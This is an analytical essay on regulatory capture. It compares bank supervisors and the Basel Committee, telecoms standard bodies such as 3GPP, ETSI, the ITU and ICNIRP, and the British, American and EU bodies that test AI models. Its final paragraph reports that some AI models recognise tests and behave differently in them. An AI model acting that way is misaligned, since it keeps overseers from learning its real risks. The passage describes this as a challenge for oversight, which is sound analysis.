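Veltrop and de Haan conclude that former finance staff are more lenient, but their survey did not measure leniency. It rated performance using general statements such as "adequately completes assigned duties", and a supervisor might expect a low mark for writing reports slowly. The self-ratings were only weakly related to the yearly evaluations that respondents reported. The survey might also understate the problem, because a lenient supervisor whose boss shared the banks' outlook could expect a high mark. It is decent evidence that a career in finance leaves supervisors with some attachment to the industry, but weak evidence about how that attachment affects supervision.

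### Coming from the industry and going to it

Votes are better evidence than self-ratings. The political scientist Jeffrey Cohen studied decisions made between 1955 and 1974 by the Federal Communications Commission, America's telecoms and broadcasting regulator. According to Veltrop and de Haan's summary of his 1986 article, commissioners who had worked in the industry supported its interests more, and continued to do so throughout their time at the agency.

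Commissioners who vote on the same case have much the same papers in front of them, so a lack of information probably does not explain why their votes differ. But presidents chose the commissioners, and a president who wanted a friendly commission could pick people from the industry who had always held friendly views. Cohen's finding therefore shows that background helps predict votes, but not that industry work shapes opinions. The prediction may be enough for someone deciding whom to appoint.

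The hope of a future industry job could also influence officials, though this would be material capture, not cognitive capture. If Beim is right that job prospects make supervisors more lenient, banks should be most eager to hire where supervisors have been lenient with them.

*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), by David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, used published CVs to follow the careers of American bank regulators and found that more of them left for private-sector jobs in periods of intense enforcement. One explanation is that strict enforcement raises an official's market value. A bank in trouble with its regulator needs people who know the rules and what examiners look for, so an ambitious supervisor has a reason to learn the rules thoroughly and enforce them.

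This counts against a simple exchange of leniency for jobs but does not rule it out. The study shows how many people moved and when, so individual banks could still have preferred to hire the more lenient supervisors. Officials who are valued for understanding the rules also have a reason to like complicated ones. In Hakenes and Schnabel's model, the hope of a better job leads a supervisor to bluff. Whether career ambition makes supervisors lenient seems to depend on what banks think they gain by hiring them.

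### Who reached the Basel Committee first

Personal ties to a committee that writes rules for many countries can bring a more basic advantage, early knowledge of what the committee plans to do. Lall (2009) argues in *Why Basel II Failed and Why Any Basel III is Doomed* that this is how large banks won the right to use their own credit-risk models.

The main lobby was the Institute of International Finance (IIF), a Washington group of major American and European banks. Peter Cooke, a former chairman of the Basel Committee, had helped found it. William McDonough, who chaired the committee during the Basel II negotiations, had worked for 22 years at a Chicago bank and was close to the IIF's managing director.

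In November 1997 the IIF began pressing for rules that recognised banks' own measures of risk. Regulators were sceptical at first. Bank of England staff saw "significant hurdles" in September 1998, and two economists at the Fed found that large American banks' rating systems were much less advanced than people had assumed. The committee's first proposals, in June 1999, covered the idea in only a few paragraphs. During 2000 its working group on credit risk started working informally with the IIF, and the second set of proposals, in January 2001, described the advanced approach in full.

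Small banks acted too late to sway the committee, which the large banks had already convinced. "We didn't get involved until quite a late stage," the vice president of an American association of community banks told Lall. The credit-risk rules barely changed between 2001 and the final text of 2004. When five emerging economies complained in 2002 that the rules would put their banks at a disadvantage, McDonough accused them of trying to "derail the whole process".

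Lall thinks early decisions become steadily harder to reverse because everyone builds on them. This matters most for technical rules that no parliament has to ratify, since ratification gives latecomers a second chance. The information that mattered was therefore about the committee's agenda, which is a different issue from regulators relying on firms for facts about the firms' own risks.

His account also gives some evidence that the industry persuaded officials. A former committee member admitted that the committee had cut the capital required for banks' trading portfolios too far after the industry convinced members that these assets were easy to sell. "In good times, it's hard to go against the banks," he said. In the 1999 draft, the highest-rated securities made from bundled loans had a risk weight of 20%. After lobbying by groups of banks that traded them, the weight fell to 7% for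 banks on the advanced approach, which cut the capital required for a £100 million holding from £1.6 million to £560,000. The committee also began to repeat in its papers the industry's claim that bundling loans spread risk efficiently.

However, Lall mostly follows requests that succeeded, and a request that matches the outcome may not have caused it. The committee had its own reasons for wanting internal models. A fair test must also count the requests that failed.

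Goldbach's *Asymmetric influence in global banking regulation* (2015) compares the positions that nine groups of actors took on Basel II with the final agreement. A group gained a point when the agreement contained something it wanted, and lost one when the agreement left out its proposal or included something it had opposed. Banks that operated internationally gained 17 points and lost 26, American regulators gained 18 and lost 18, and the Basel Committee gained 28 and lost 17.

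In Goldbach's count, the big banks lost more often than they won, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they controlled the process. But the count gives every issue the same weight. The right to use internal models was probably worth more to the banks than many of the points they lost, and lobbyists have an incentive to ask for more than they expect to get.

Young's *Transnational regulatory capture* (2012) draws on archives and interviews with participants in the negotiations. Young agrees with Lall that private lobbyists had unprecedented access, but found that access did not always lead to influence, and that influence sometimes made the rules stricter. His doctoral thesis, *Private sector influence and the international political economy of banking regulation* (2010), covers lobbying campaigns in five countries as well as international ones. Their success depended heavily on whether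 businesses were divided. No single condition was enough for success, and the combination that was enough was "highly fragile".

Divisions within an industry can explain how lobbying may tighten a rule. For example, Haselmann, Sarkar and colleagues (2022) report in *The Political Economy of Financial Regulation* that smaller German and French banks supported higher capital requirements for banks that used internal models, because they thought the models gave large banks an unfair advantage.

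Goldbach also qualifies Lall's point about timing. He found that international alliances of banks and regulators shaped Basel II at the same time as national alliances of firms and politicians. A national group that arrived late could still succeed if it raised enough alarm at home, because the committee decides by consensus and one determined member can hold up a decision. Leaks from the committee later revealed how often members used that power.

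### The leaked positions

The committee meets behind closed doors and has never taken a formal vote. But the trade publication Risk.net reported which countries' officials supported or opposed particular proposals, presumably from leaks. Haselmann and colleagues combined these reports with speeches, parliamentary papers and news stories to record officials' positions on 30 issues, eight from Basel II and 22 from its successor, Basel III. The data cover Britain, France, Germany, Japan and the United States, plus the European Union for Basel III.

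They then read the comments that banks sent to the committee on each proposal. For each country they recorded the position of its largest bank, the "national champion", and that of smaller banks. This gave 172 pairs of positions, and officials opposed the proposal in 36 of them.

| Position of the country's largest bank | Officials opposed the proposal | Officials did not oppose it |
|---|---|---|
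| Objected more than other countries' largest banks | 28 | 8 |
| Objected about as much as the others | 8 | 75 |
| Did not object | 0 | 53 |

Officials never opposed a proposal that their champion accepted. Each step in the champion's opposition, from none to weak to strong, made officials 30 percentage points more likely to object. On issues that affected some champions more than others, the increase was 45 points. Small banks' views made no difference once Haselmann and colleagues accounted for the champion's.

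Yet officials did not object in 83 of the 119 cases in which their champion did. They usually let a rule through when large banks everywhere disliked it about equally, and usually resisted when their champion stood to lose more than its rivals. This pattern looks more like national competition than a shared outlook, because officials who had simply come to think like bankers should have found the objections at least as convincing when every large bank was making them.

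The data probably make officials and their champions seem to agree more often than they did. Haselmann and colleagues counted silence as not opposing, so an unreported objection would not be counted. Journalists at a trade publication are most likely to hear about a dispute when a big bank is also complaining. An official who quietly opposed a rule that the banks liked might never have appeared in the news, which could partly explain the zero in the table.

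Eleven of the 30 proposals were weakened, delayed or never adopted. The regression results imply that these eleven included all eight proposals that affected the champions unequally, but only three of the other 22. Five of the eight ended with no new rule. American and British officials resisted new rules on trading, which mattered most to their investment banks, while European officials blocked rules that would have raised capital requirements on lending.

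Haselmann and colleagues compare the final rule with the published proposal, so a rule that banks had shaped before publication would count as undiluted. If influence began as early as Lall thinks, this measure misses much of it. But their results count against Lall's prediction that any Basel III would fail as Basel II had. For example, the new requirements for banks to hold enough cash and easily sold assets passed almost unchanged.

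### What the speeches add

The leaked positions belong to countries, so they can't show whether former bankers behave differently from their colleagues. To study individuals, Haselmann and colleagues collected about 1,500 speeches that officials gave between 2009 and 2016. They used software to pick out sentences about regulation and compare the number of positive and negative words.

The probability that a speech supported regulation fell by nine or ten percentage points in the months after the committee published proposals that threatened the speaker's national champion more than its rivals. The speakers' tone on unrelated subjects, such as inflation, stayed the same, so they had not just become gloomier.

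The researchers then compared officials who had worked for more than five years at a large bank with the rest. On the proposals that affected champions unequally, a typical change in the champion's position (one standard deviation) shifted the probability of a supportive speech by about 4 percentage points among the former bankers. Among the others the shift was about 1.5 points, which could have been chance. Across all the proposals, the difference between the two groups could also have been chance. The comparison covers only what officials said in public, not the positions they took in the committee, so Haselmann and colleagues' claim in their abstract that former bankers drive the effect is too strong.

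Their most striking example is Andreas Dombret, who oversaw banking supervision on the Bundesbank's executive board. In October 2015 he called output floors "a reasonable approach" because they limited the complexity of the rules. In November 2016, shortly before a round of negotiations, he said that one of Germany's two main aims was "not introducing an output floor". The rules had not become simpler in between, and a floor would have hurt Germany's largest bank.

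One good sign of capture is that officials drop a principle when it stops suiting the industry, and Dombret's reversal fits that pattern. But he introduced the German aims as "a German perspective", so he may have been stating his country's negotiating position rather than his own opinion. He may also have learned more by then about how a floor would affect German banks. His background alone can't explain the change, because he already had the same background in October 2015. Germany also eventually accepted a floor, in the 2017 agreement.

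Other examples are weaker. Andrew Bailey, a senior British regulator, first said that raising capital standards did not damage lending. Later he disagreed with people who thought that banks still needed "markedly more capital". He could consistently believe both that the earlier increases did no harm and that banks didn't need another large one, but a computer that counts positive and negative words would still record a change.

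Haselmann, Sarkar and colleagues (2023) report the same main figures in a later presentation of *Political Economy of Financial Regulation*. Sarkar's web page has since changed its description of the evidence from "leaked voting records" to "leaked records", which is more accurate because the committee doesn't vote. The page still includes the claim that former bankers drive the effect.

### Outlook, country or career

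Haselmann and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis "cannot clearly differentiate between these alternative explanations", though they think the large banks' influence is the most likely. Officials might defend their national champion because they share its outlook, because its failure would damage the country, or because they hope to work there.

Haselmann and colleagues tested the national explanation by comparing countries where small banks have a large share of the market with countries where they don't. Officials followed the champion just as closely in both, so they conclude that concern for the country's financial stability was probably not the reason. The test is weaker than it looks, because the collapse of the largest bank could be the greatest threat to the financial system even in a country with hundreds of healthy small banks. An official with no sympathy for bankers would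 still try to avoid it.

Officials also say openly that they want to protect their banks' competitive position. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the American government for Congress, reported in *Bank Capital Reforms* (2025) that one of the American members' two main aims in the final Basel III negotiations was to bring the rules for foreign banks closer to the American ones, for "a more level playing field". In *US has got what it wanted from Basel, say former regulators*, a Risk.net article, one former regulator says that Basel has been "essentially driven by the US interest". He was arguing that America should stay on the committee, so he had a reason to exaggerate, but he clearly did not think defending national interests was something to hide.

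An OECD working paper, *The political economy of the G20 agenda on financial regulation*, finds that countries with large banking sectors and globally important banks have a better record of implementing internationally agreed rules. This is surprising if such banks control their regulators, but less so if the countries with most to lose from a crisis want every country to follow the same rules. These countries may also have a better record because negotiators had often already dropped the rules those banks disliked most.

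Comparing former bankers with other officials doesn't separate the effect of a shared outlook from that of personal ties or career interests either. Someone who spent ten years at a bank may share its way of thinking, but may also have friends there and a good chance of going back. Or they may simply understand the bank's objections better than their colleagues do, and some of those objections may be right.

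The economist Takeo Hoshi developed this last possibility in *Comments on "The Political Economy of Financial Regulation"* (Hoshi 2023). Nobody knows exactly what a proposed rule will do, so the committee consults banks. A country's officials and its champion tend to receive similar information, so they may reach the same conclusion independently. This could also explain the table, because the officials most likely to see a rule's faults are those whose banks it affects most.

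Hoshi also asks whether a weaker rule is necessarily worse. Reasonable people can disagree about whether an output floor does more good than harm, for example, and what Haselmann and colleagues call watering down may sometimes be a correction. Hoshi adds that consensus may be working as it should if it stops the committee from forcing one model of banking on every country. This is a fair point about individual proposals but a less convincing defence of all eight unequal ones, since it would be odd if every one had deserved to be weakened, delayed or dropped.

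### Evidence that could settle it

Commain (2022), who studied 29 issues in Basel III, counts lobbying as influential only if the policy changed, the lobbyists got what they wanted, and one can trace the change to the lobbying. The leaks are evidence of the first two conditions but not the third.

Dated internal notes would help a great deal in showing whether a bank influenced officials. If officials objected to a proposal in a note written before the bank contacted them, the bank did not cause the objection. If they dropped their support soon after meeting the bank, and their own staff's analysis had not changed, influence is much more likely. The notes could also show whether officials repeated the bank's figures or calculated their own. Matching the notes to their writers' careers could show whether former bankers gave different advice from colleagues who worked on the same proposal.

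An experiment could test some of the remaining explanations. Hoshi suggests a survey that would show whether officials react differently to the same information depending on its source. Researchers could, for instance, give officials the same analysis of an imaginary rule, randomly telling some that it came from a bank and others that it came from a university. If former bankers trusted the analysis more when they thought a bank had written it, that would be good evidence of a shared outlook. A second version could vary whether the rule hurt a bank at home or one abroad, to measure national loyalty. Career motives are harder to test with a survey, because anonymous answers don't affect anyone's job prospects. Researchers could instead compare the real decisions of officials close to retirement with those of colleagues who might still move to a bank.

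For its 2025 report, GAO read nearly 600 internal papers from the American agencies, including briefing notes, talking points and emails, and examined how the agencies' positions changed and what information they used. It found that the agencies had generally analysed the proposals well and had done their own work as well as meeting the industry. But the public version of the report leaves out the agencies' positions, which they considered too sensitive to publish.

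Outsiders have little chance of getting the rest. The committee expects its members to keep discussions and internal papers confidential, according to a second GAO report, *Bank Capital Reforms* (2026). American officials defend this as necessary for frank discussion. Between 2019 and 2024 the Fed received only two freedom-of-information requests about the committee's work, and refused to release what it found. The OCC had not told its staff whether to keep their Basel papers as official records, so some of them may already be lost.

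## What happens when companies write the telecoms standards?

The Basel Committee keeps its papers confidential, but anyone can download those of 3GPP, the mobile-network partnership, for free, as *Channel Coding Toward 6G* (2024) points out. They show a deeper dependence on industry than in banking, where officials at least wrote the formula themselves. In 3GPP, companies' engineers write the rules, and governments mostly adopt them.

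### How satellites got into the 5G standard

Mobile networks are designed for phones connecting to a fixed mast a few kilometres away. A satellite 600 km up moves at about 7.5 km a second, which can shift a 2 GHz signal by about 46 kHz. A basic 5G signal consists of many narrow carriers only 15 kHz apart, so a phone that did not correct for the satellite's motion would pick up the wrong ones.

3GPP publishes its specifications in numbered releases. Its members first considered satellites in Release 14, according to *A Tutorial on Non-Terrestrial Networks* (2024). *6G* (2024) explains that a topic usually begins as a *study item*, in which members examine whether an idea would work without promising to standardise it. If they want to go on, they open a *work item* to write the rules. Members studied satellites in Releases 15 and 16 and added them to the 5G specifications in Release 17, finished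 in 2022.

According to *Networking for the Metaverse* (2023), a project normally moves from requirements to overall design to detailed protocols, with different working groups responsible for each stage. Companies submit written contributions at every stage. One might propose a paragraph for the specification, and another might submit simulations suggesting that its method outperforms a rival's. Delegates debate these papers at meetings, and the chair looks for wording that nobody persistently opposes, which counts as consensus. Members can vote if they fail to agree, but votes are rare.

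For satellites, members settled on a method in which the phone finds its own position with a system such as GPS, receives the satellite's orbit from the network, and uses both to correct its signal before transmitting. This cost smartphone makers little because their phones already had GPS, but makers of cheap wireless sensors had to add a positioning chip.

After a senior 3GPP group approves a specification, the regional partners put it through their own procedures (*Convergence and Next Generation Networks*, 2010). In Europe the partner is ETSI, which can also turn technical limits from 3GPP into a formal European Standard. Under ETSI's directives (2026), national standards bodies must then stop competing work, adopt the European Standard and withdraw national standards that conflict with it. If the standard is *harmonised*, the law presumes that a product which follows it meets the matching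 legal requirements.

A sentence that an engineer drafted for an employer can end up determining which phones are legal to sell. National regulators still have strong power over satellite operators, which can't transmit without a licence for the frequencies. They use this power to decide who may provide the service, but they have much less say in how the phones work.

### Who writes and who chairs

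3GPP's members had submitted almost a million contributions on 5G by October 2023, according to the business publisher PYMNTS (2024). Six companies (Ericsson, Huawei, Nokia, Qualcomm, Samsung and ZTE) wrote 54% of those submitted since 2016. They made up about 1% of the membership, so each submitted, on average, more than a hundred times as many as a typical other member. IEEE ComSoc's *ABI Research* (2023) summarises a market-research count in which Huawei, Ericsson and Nokia also led in approved contributions. Makers of network equipment were by far the most active group, and government research institutes were the least active, behind even the operators that buy the equipment.

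Companies also supply the people who run the meetings. In 2025 members filled 17 of the 18 chairs and 30 of the 38 vice-chairs, and 3GPP (2025) lists the new officials with their employers. The working groups that voted in August chose four chairs, from Ericsson, Huawei, InterDigital and Motorola, and eleven vice-chairs, according to TelecomTV's *Running towards Rel-19 freeze*. All fifteen came from companies, though some of the Chinese companies are state-owned. InterDigital earns most of its money by licensing patents, and a company whose patented method enters a standard can collect fees from everyone who uses the standard. 3GPP requires chairs to be impartial, but they still decide when a meeting has reached consensus.

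Counting contributions is a crude way to measure influence because, as PYMNTS warns, some only correct the wording while others rest on months of simulation. More importantly, the six companies are rivals, so Nokia's engineers have good reason to look for mistakes in Huawei's simulations. When a bank told the FSA that its credit model was sound, no competitor was there to object. The resulting telecoms standards work well enough for billions of phones, which supports the view that reliance on industry is mostly legitimate.

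Competition protects the public less on questions where all the large companies want the same thing. For example, none of them gains by arguing for a simpler standard with fewer patents. Operators, phone buyers and governments might want one, but they contribute much less, though they can join if they make the effort. In November 2025 the partnership admitted IALA, the international body for lighthouses, buoys and other aids to navigation, and expected coastal states' ministries to come with it.

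### Votes at ETSI and the law of 2022

When ETSI's members can't agree, the way they vote depends on the decision. For European Standards that ETSI starts on its own initiative, national delegations vote, and larger countries have more votes. In most other matters, each member votes for itself, and the same scale sets its votes and its contribution to ETSI's budget, so companies with more telecoms turnover pay more and have more votes. A proposal needs 71% of the votes cast, and a corporate group votes only once, however many of its subsidiaries are members.

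Suppose ten large companies had 30 votes each and 500 small members had one each. The large companies would hold 300 of the 800 votes, or 37.5%, and the small members would hold 62.5%. If a proposal needed more than 62.5% to pass, the large companies could together block anything, though neither group could pass a proposal alone.

The European Commission complained in 2022 that ETSI's rules gave some corporate interests uneven voting power. Its concern was greatest where the Commission itself had asked for a standard to support EU law, since a company from outside the EU could then help to decide what European law meant in practice. In the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2480* (2022), legislators reserved three kinds of decision on such standards for representatives of national standards bodies:

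- whether to accept the Commission's request
- whether to open the new projects needed to meet it
- whether to adopt, revise or withdraw the standard

The rule has applied since July 2023. The stated reason was that national bodies are best placed to ensure that these decisions take account of the EU's interests and values and the public interest.

The change was limited. Companies still draft the standards, and the law still requires standards to be "market-driven" and to rest on consensus. Under ETSI's current directives, companies also keep their weighted votes on documents meant for regulatory use in the EU that the Commission has not formally requested. National bodies such as Germany's DIN are private associations with many company experts on their committees, so a large manufacturer that loses its vote at ETSI can argue its case in several national committees instead.

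Critics thought even this law went too far. *In Support of Market-Driven Standards*, from ECIPE, a Brussels think tank that favours open trade, disputes the assumption that foreign multinationals had undue influence. In a longer paper, ECIPE (2023) warned that standards would take longer if every national body had to form a position, and compared the law to cracking "a nut with a sledgehammer". ETSI (2022) welcomed a stronger role for national bodies in accepting or refusing requests, but wanted international companies to keep helping to prepare standards.

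In October 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the whole standardisation law. It wants to cut the average time for making a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The six-year average does not show whether ECIPE was right, because standards were slow before 2023 too. The proposal would also clarify when the Commission may use *common specifications*, technical rules it adopts itself when no suitable standard is ready. These would give officials an alternative to a text they dislike, if they can find people outside the industry able to write one. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomes the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes open-source software, and notes its new transparency and inclusivity requirements.

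### A shared belief in monopoly

Companies' control of drafting does not prove that officials have come to think like them. An older telecoms case seems closer to cognitive capture. For most of the twentieth century, a single organisation ran each country's telephone network, usually the post office or a state company, though in the United States it was the private firm AT&T.

Cowhey (1990), in *The international telecommunications regime*, studied the rules by which these monopolies dealt with each other. He described an *epistemic community*, a network of experts with shared beliefs about their field. Its members believed that national monopolies were the best suppliers of telephone services and equipment and should provide international calls jointly. The rules followed these beliefs and protected the monopolies from competition.

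Cowhey also argued that strong domestic political incentives reinforced the belief and helped keep the system in place. Politicians had reason to protect a telephone monopoly whatever the experts thought, because it employed many voters, bought its equipment from local factories and could use expensive long-distance calls to keep local ones cheap.

The two explanations implied different outcomes once technology made competition practical and its supporters won the political argument. The American government broke up AT&T in 1984, and Britain and Japan privatised their monopolies at about the same time. In Cowhey's account, the international regime gave way after the political attack at home. If the experts' belief had been enough to sustain the system, it should have lasted longer. But new technology also gave honest experts a good reason to change their minds, so the timing doesn't show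 that their belief had never mattered.

Krasner, in *Global Communications and National Power*, explains the same period without relying much on belief. Telephone systems have to connect, and before the 1980s every country gained from agreeing on how to connect them, so countries had little to fight about. When states disagreed about basic principles and some were much stronger than others, as in radio broadcasting, the strong ones did as they pleased. On this account, telecoms officials could have agreed for decades without sharing a doctrine.

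Cowhey's case is also an awkward example of capture because in many countries the regulator and the monopoly were the same organisation. An official who believed in monopoly shared his employer's view, so nobody can tell whether the industry had persuaded him.

### Who takes part in international standards

In *The New Global Rulers*, a wider study of private standard-setting, the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli argue that governments hand rule-making to private bodies partly because regulators lack the expertise and money to do it themselves. They surveyed managers at leading companies in five countries about two such bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which together make 85% of international product standards. According to the University of Oxford's *Demystifying Private Sector Standards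 Bodies*, these bodies often left out some of the people their standards affected, and China and India were frequently under-represented.

*Standards for global markets* (Büthe and Mattli, 2010) argues that companies must take part in setting standards to get the ones they want. Those that do also need early information and a united position. *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (Büthe and Mattli, 2011) uses this to explain why European interests tend to win in product standards and American ones in financial rules. European countries have institutions that spread news of planned product standards and combine companies' views into one position, while the United States has such institutions only in finance. Similarly, in Lall's account, large banks reached the Basel Committee before small ones knew what was at stake. But Büthe and Mattli's evidence comes from company managers,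 who can report their own influence better than what officials believed.

Klotz (2023) collected 49,076 contributions that governments, companies and others made to the ITU's standards work between 2000 and September 2022 for *Who drives the international standardisation of telecommunication and digitalisation?* Chinese organisations made about 4% of the contributions in 2002, 31% in 2010 and 55% in 2021. Over the whole period, 78 Chinese organisations submitted 16,952 contributions, while 132 American ones submitted 4,479. Five Chinese companies accounted for almost a quarter of the total. Klotz did not record which contributions the ITU accepted, so the figures measure effort better than success.

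### Facial recognition at the ITU

*Chinese tech groups shaping UN facial recognition standards*, a Financial Times article from December 2019, used leaked documents to report that ZTE, Dahua, China Telecom and other Chinese companies were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and video surveillance. It said developing countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia commonly adopt ITU standards as policy, and that China had agreed to supply many of them with infrastructure and surveillance technology. Richard Wingfield of Global Partners Digital, a company that works on human rights online, said African states tended to go along with the proposals because "they don't have the resources to develop standards themselves".

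Human rights lawyers objected that the drafts were closer to policy than to technical specifications, LiCAS.news reported. One draft for facial recognition required systems to store the facial data they detected. Cameras can work together without storing faces, though they may need a common image format. A ministry with no specialists of its own might copy the whole standard into a tender without noticing that it had made a decision about privacy. The companies that wrote the draft would already comply, while competitors would have to redesign their products.

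There is a reasonable case for Chinese companies' role in writing ITU standards. European and North American companies dominate 3GPP and several internet standards bodies, according to the Financial Times, and companies from elsewhere tend to have influence at the ITU. The Chinese companies were using an open procedure much as Ericsson and Nokia use 3GPP's. ITU standards are voluntary until a government writes them into law, and any of the organisation's roughly 190 member states can object to a draft.

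These formal rights are of little use to a state that has nobody to send. Still, the report relies on draft proposals and on the judgement of people like Wingfield, and it does not count the governments that adopted a surveillance standard, or those that would have bought the same cameras without one. It is good evidence of who did the drafting, but the effect on African law is plausible and unmeasured. A government's acceptance of a standard also does not show that its outlook changed. Its officials may have disliked the standard but had no alternative, as the second view would predict, or they may have wanted the surveillance.

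### The dispute over radio-exposure limits

The International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection (ICNIRP) faces almost the opposite charge. This small group of scientists, rather than companies, drafts recommended limits on people's exposure to radio waves, including those from phones and masts. Its limits are the most widely used in the world, according to Microwave News' *New Challenge to ICNIRP*. In a statement reproduced in EMF Refugee's *How independent is ICNIRP?* (2016), ICNIRP says it takes no money from industry and its members can't hold jobs or other interests that compromise their independence.

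ICNIRP sets its limits on the assumption that radio waves do harm by heating the body. It takes 4 watts per kilogram of body weight, averaged over the whole body, as the level at which harmful heating might begin. It sets the limit for workers at a tenth of that and for the public at a fiftieth, or 0.08 watts per kilogram.

In June 2020 two members of the European Parliament, Klaus Buchner and Michèle Rivasi, published a report that accused ICNIRP of conflicts of interest and corporate capture. According to Microwave News, a newsletter critical of ICNIRP, they wanted to disband it and create a new public body. Critics call ICNIRP a closed circle because its members choose their successors and often stay involved after they leave. ICNIRP still lists Rodney Croft, its chair until July 2024, among its experts. In 2023 Microwave News also complained that physicists and engineers dominated the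 commission and that it had no medical doctors, although two were about to join. A rival group of scientists has listed what it considers 14 false assumptions behind the exposure limits, starting with the idea that only heating does harm.

ICNIRP's defenders can cite a 2024 review for the World Health Organization (WHO) that pooled dozens of studies and found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer. Its lead author, Ken Karipidis, was also ICNIRP's vice-chair, so the review does little to answer the charge of a closed circle. According to EHN's *WHO-backed reviews on wireless health effects fail to assure safety, scientists warn*, critics from the rival group argue that the WHO's reviews left out sound studies and included flawed, industry-funded ones. Cancer registries are a better check because neither side controls them, and they show no rise in brain tumours in step with the spread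 of mobile phones since the 1990s. That is strong evidence against a large cancer risk, though it does not rule out every other effect.

The critics' strongest argument concerns the commission's membership. People with similar training may share a blind spot, as the IMF's economists did before 2008, and banning members from industry jobs does not prevent this. But phone companies' approval of the conclusion doesn't show that physicists got the habit of thinking about heating from them. The rival group is also made up largely of people who already doubted the limits. A closed membership and a result that suits the industry are not enough to show capture without evidence that the industry influenced who joined the commission or what its members concluded.

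### Finding out whether officials change their minds

The telecoms evidence is much stronger for firms' control of drafting than for changes in officials' beliefs. Researchers can count contributions and list chairs' employers, but none of these studies tracked officials' beliefs before and after they worked with the industry. Cohen's study of American telecoms commissioners, which relied on their votes, did not either.

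A researcher could survey officials from national regulators before they attend their first 3GPP or ITU meeting and again two years later, and survey colleagues in similar jobs who don't attend at the same times. Ideally, the regulators would choose at random which willing officials to send, because those keenest to go may already like the industry.

The questions should separate learning from a change of outlook. Some should have answers that engineers can check, such as how far a satellite's motion shifts a signal, and the officials who went should get better at these. Others should involve a trade-off between the interests of the industry and the public, such as whether a standard should favour unpatented methods or require cameras to store faces. If the officials who went moved towards the companies' views on those questions, the researcher could ask for their reasons, then show them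 independent evidence against those reasons and see whether they reconsidered.

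## How far do AI oversight bodies depend on the companies?

Because AI models are software, outsiders with access can test them directly, whereas bank supervisors could not rerun RBS's lending to see who would default. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before their public release. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tests models, and the European Union's AI Office enforces a law on them. Officials who run their own tests rely less on what firms tell them, but they need the firms to give them access, and they may have learned to test models while working for one of those firms.

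### Money, staff and pay

Britain's AI Security Institute reports a budget of £66 million a year and a technical staff of more than 100. It also has priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. According to Transformer's article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the American centre, CAISI, had about $15 million in 2026, a third of it from a government loan, and the British institute has more than three times as many staff. A bill in the House of Representatives would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million, still far less than the British budget.

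The American centre has also had trouble keeping a leader. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Transformer suggests that the administration's hostility to Anthropic was part of the reason. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and Arvind Raman, who runs the centre's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), became acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The centre still had no permanent director in November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff now reported informally to a White House office.

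NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, titled with the centre's new name, describes the centre as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government. The centre's position is a little like that of the Minerals Management Service, which had to both promote offshore drilling and make it safe, though the AI centre has no rules to enforce.

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, had more than 125 staff in 2025 by the Commission's count, including lawyers, economists and administrators as well as engineers. Its funding comes from the Commission's wider digital budget, so it is hard to compare with that of the British and American bodies. Its first head, Lucilla Sioli, was a career Commission official, whereas the British and American bodies have recruited heavily from AI companies.

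AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led the governance team at OpenAI and also advises the prime minister. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The interim director, Adam Beaumont, came from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the chair, Ian Hogarth, is a technology investor. In the United States, Paul Christiano, who had run a team at OpenAI, became head of AI safety in 2024. According to Axios' *Biden administration taps top AI talent* (2024), those who joined with him included people from the Commerce Department, the White House and two universities.

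These people took a large pay cut, or at least turned down a large rise. In 2025 AISI advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000, while OpenAI and Anthropic advertised research jobs at several hundred thousand dollars, not counting shares. Peter Wallich, a former adviser at the institute, said in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that pay was only one obstacle to hiring. Slow promotion frustrates specialists, and security clearance can keep out experts who have not lived in Britain for long. Anonymous recruitment, which is meant to be fair, can make it harder to spot someone with a rare skill. The institute got around some of these obstacles with quicker hiring procedures, and Wallich thinks its mission attracts people whom the pay would not.

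### Seeing a model before release

AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. Companies give it access before release, and AISI says close collaboration lets it both see how they develop models and support their safety decisions. CAISI works the same way. It had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic from 2024, and in May 2026 it announced others with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Transformer reports that the Commerce Department removed its web page about the three new agreements later that month without explanation.

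The EU has much stronger powers on paper. Under the AI Act (2024), the Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model and run its own evaluation, if necessary with access to the source code. It can order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these powers. But it doesn't require companies to let officials test a model before release. A voluntary code of practice, which Meta refused to sign, commits signatories to send the AI Office a report on a powerful model's risks around the time of its launch.

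So none of the three bodies has a general legal right to test a model before its public release. This matters even if the testers are very good. Suppose a model will help with a cyberattack in one of every 1,000 attempts to trick it. A tester with time for 500 attempts has a 39% chance of seeing this at least once, and one with time for 5,000 has a 99% chance. If the company decides when access begins and how heavily the testers can use the model, it influences what they find even if it hides no results.

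Some models also recognise tests and behave differently in them, and more attempts don't fix that. *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a workshop where about 40 specialists from AI companies, testing organisations and government discussed the problem. They thought that sending prompts to a model and reading its answers was no longer enough. Testers might need to see the model's unedited reasoning and its internal workings, which only the developer can show them. The participants also accepted the companies' main objection, that deeper access creates more opportunities for theft or misuse.

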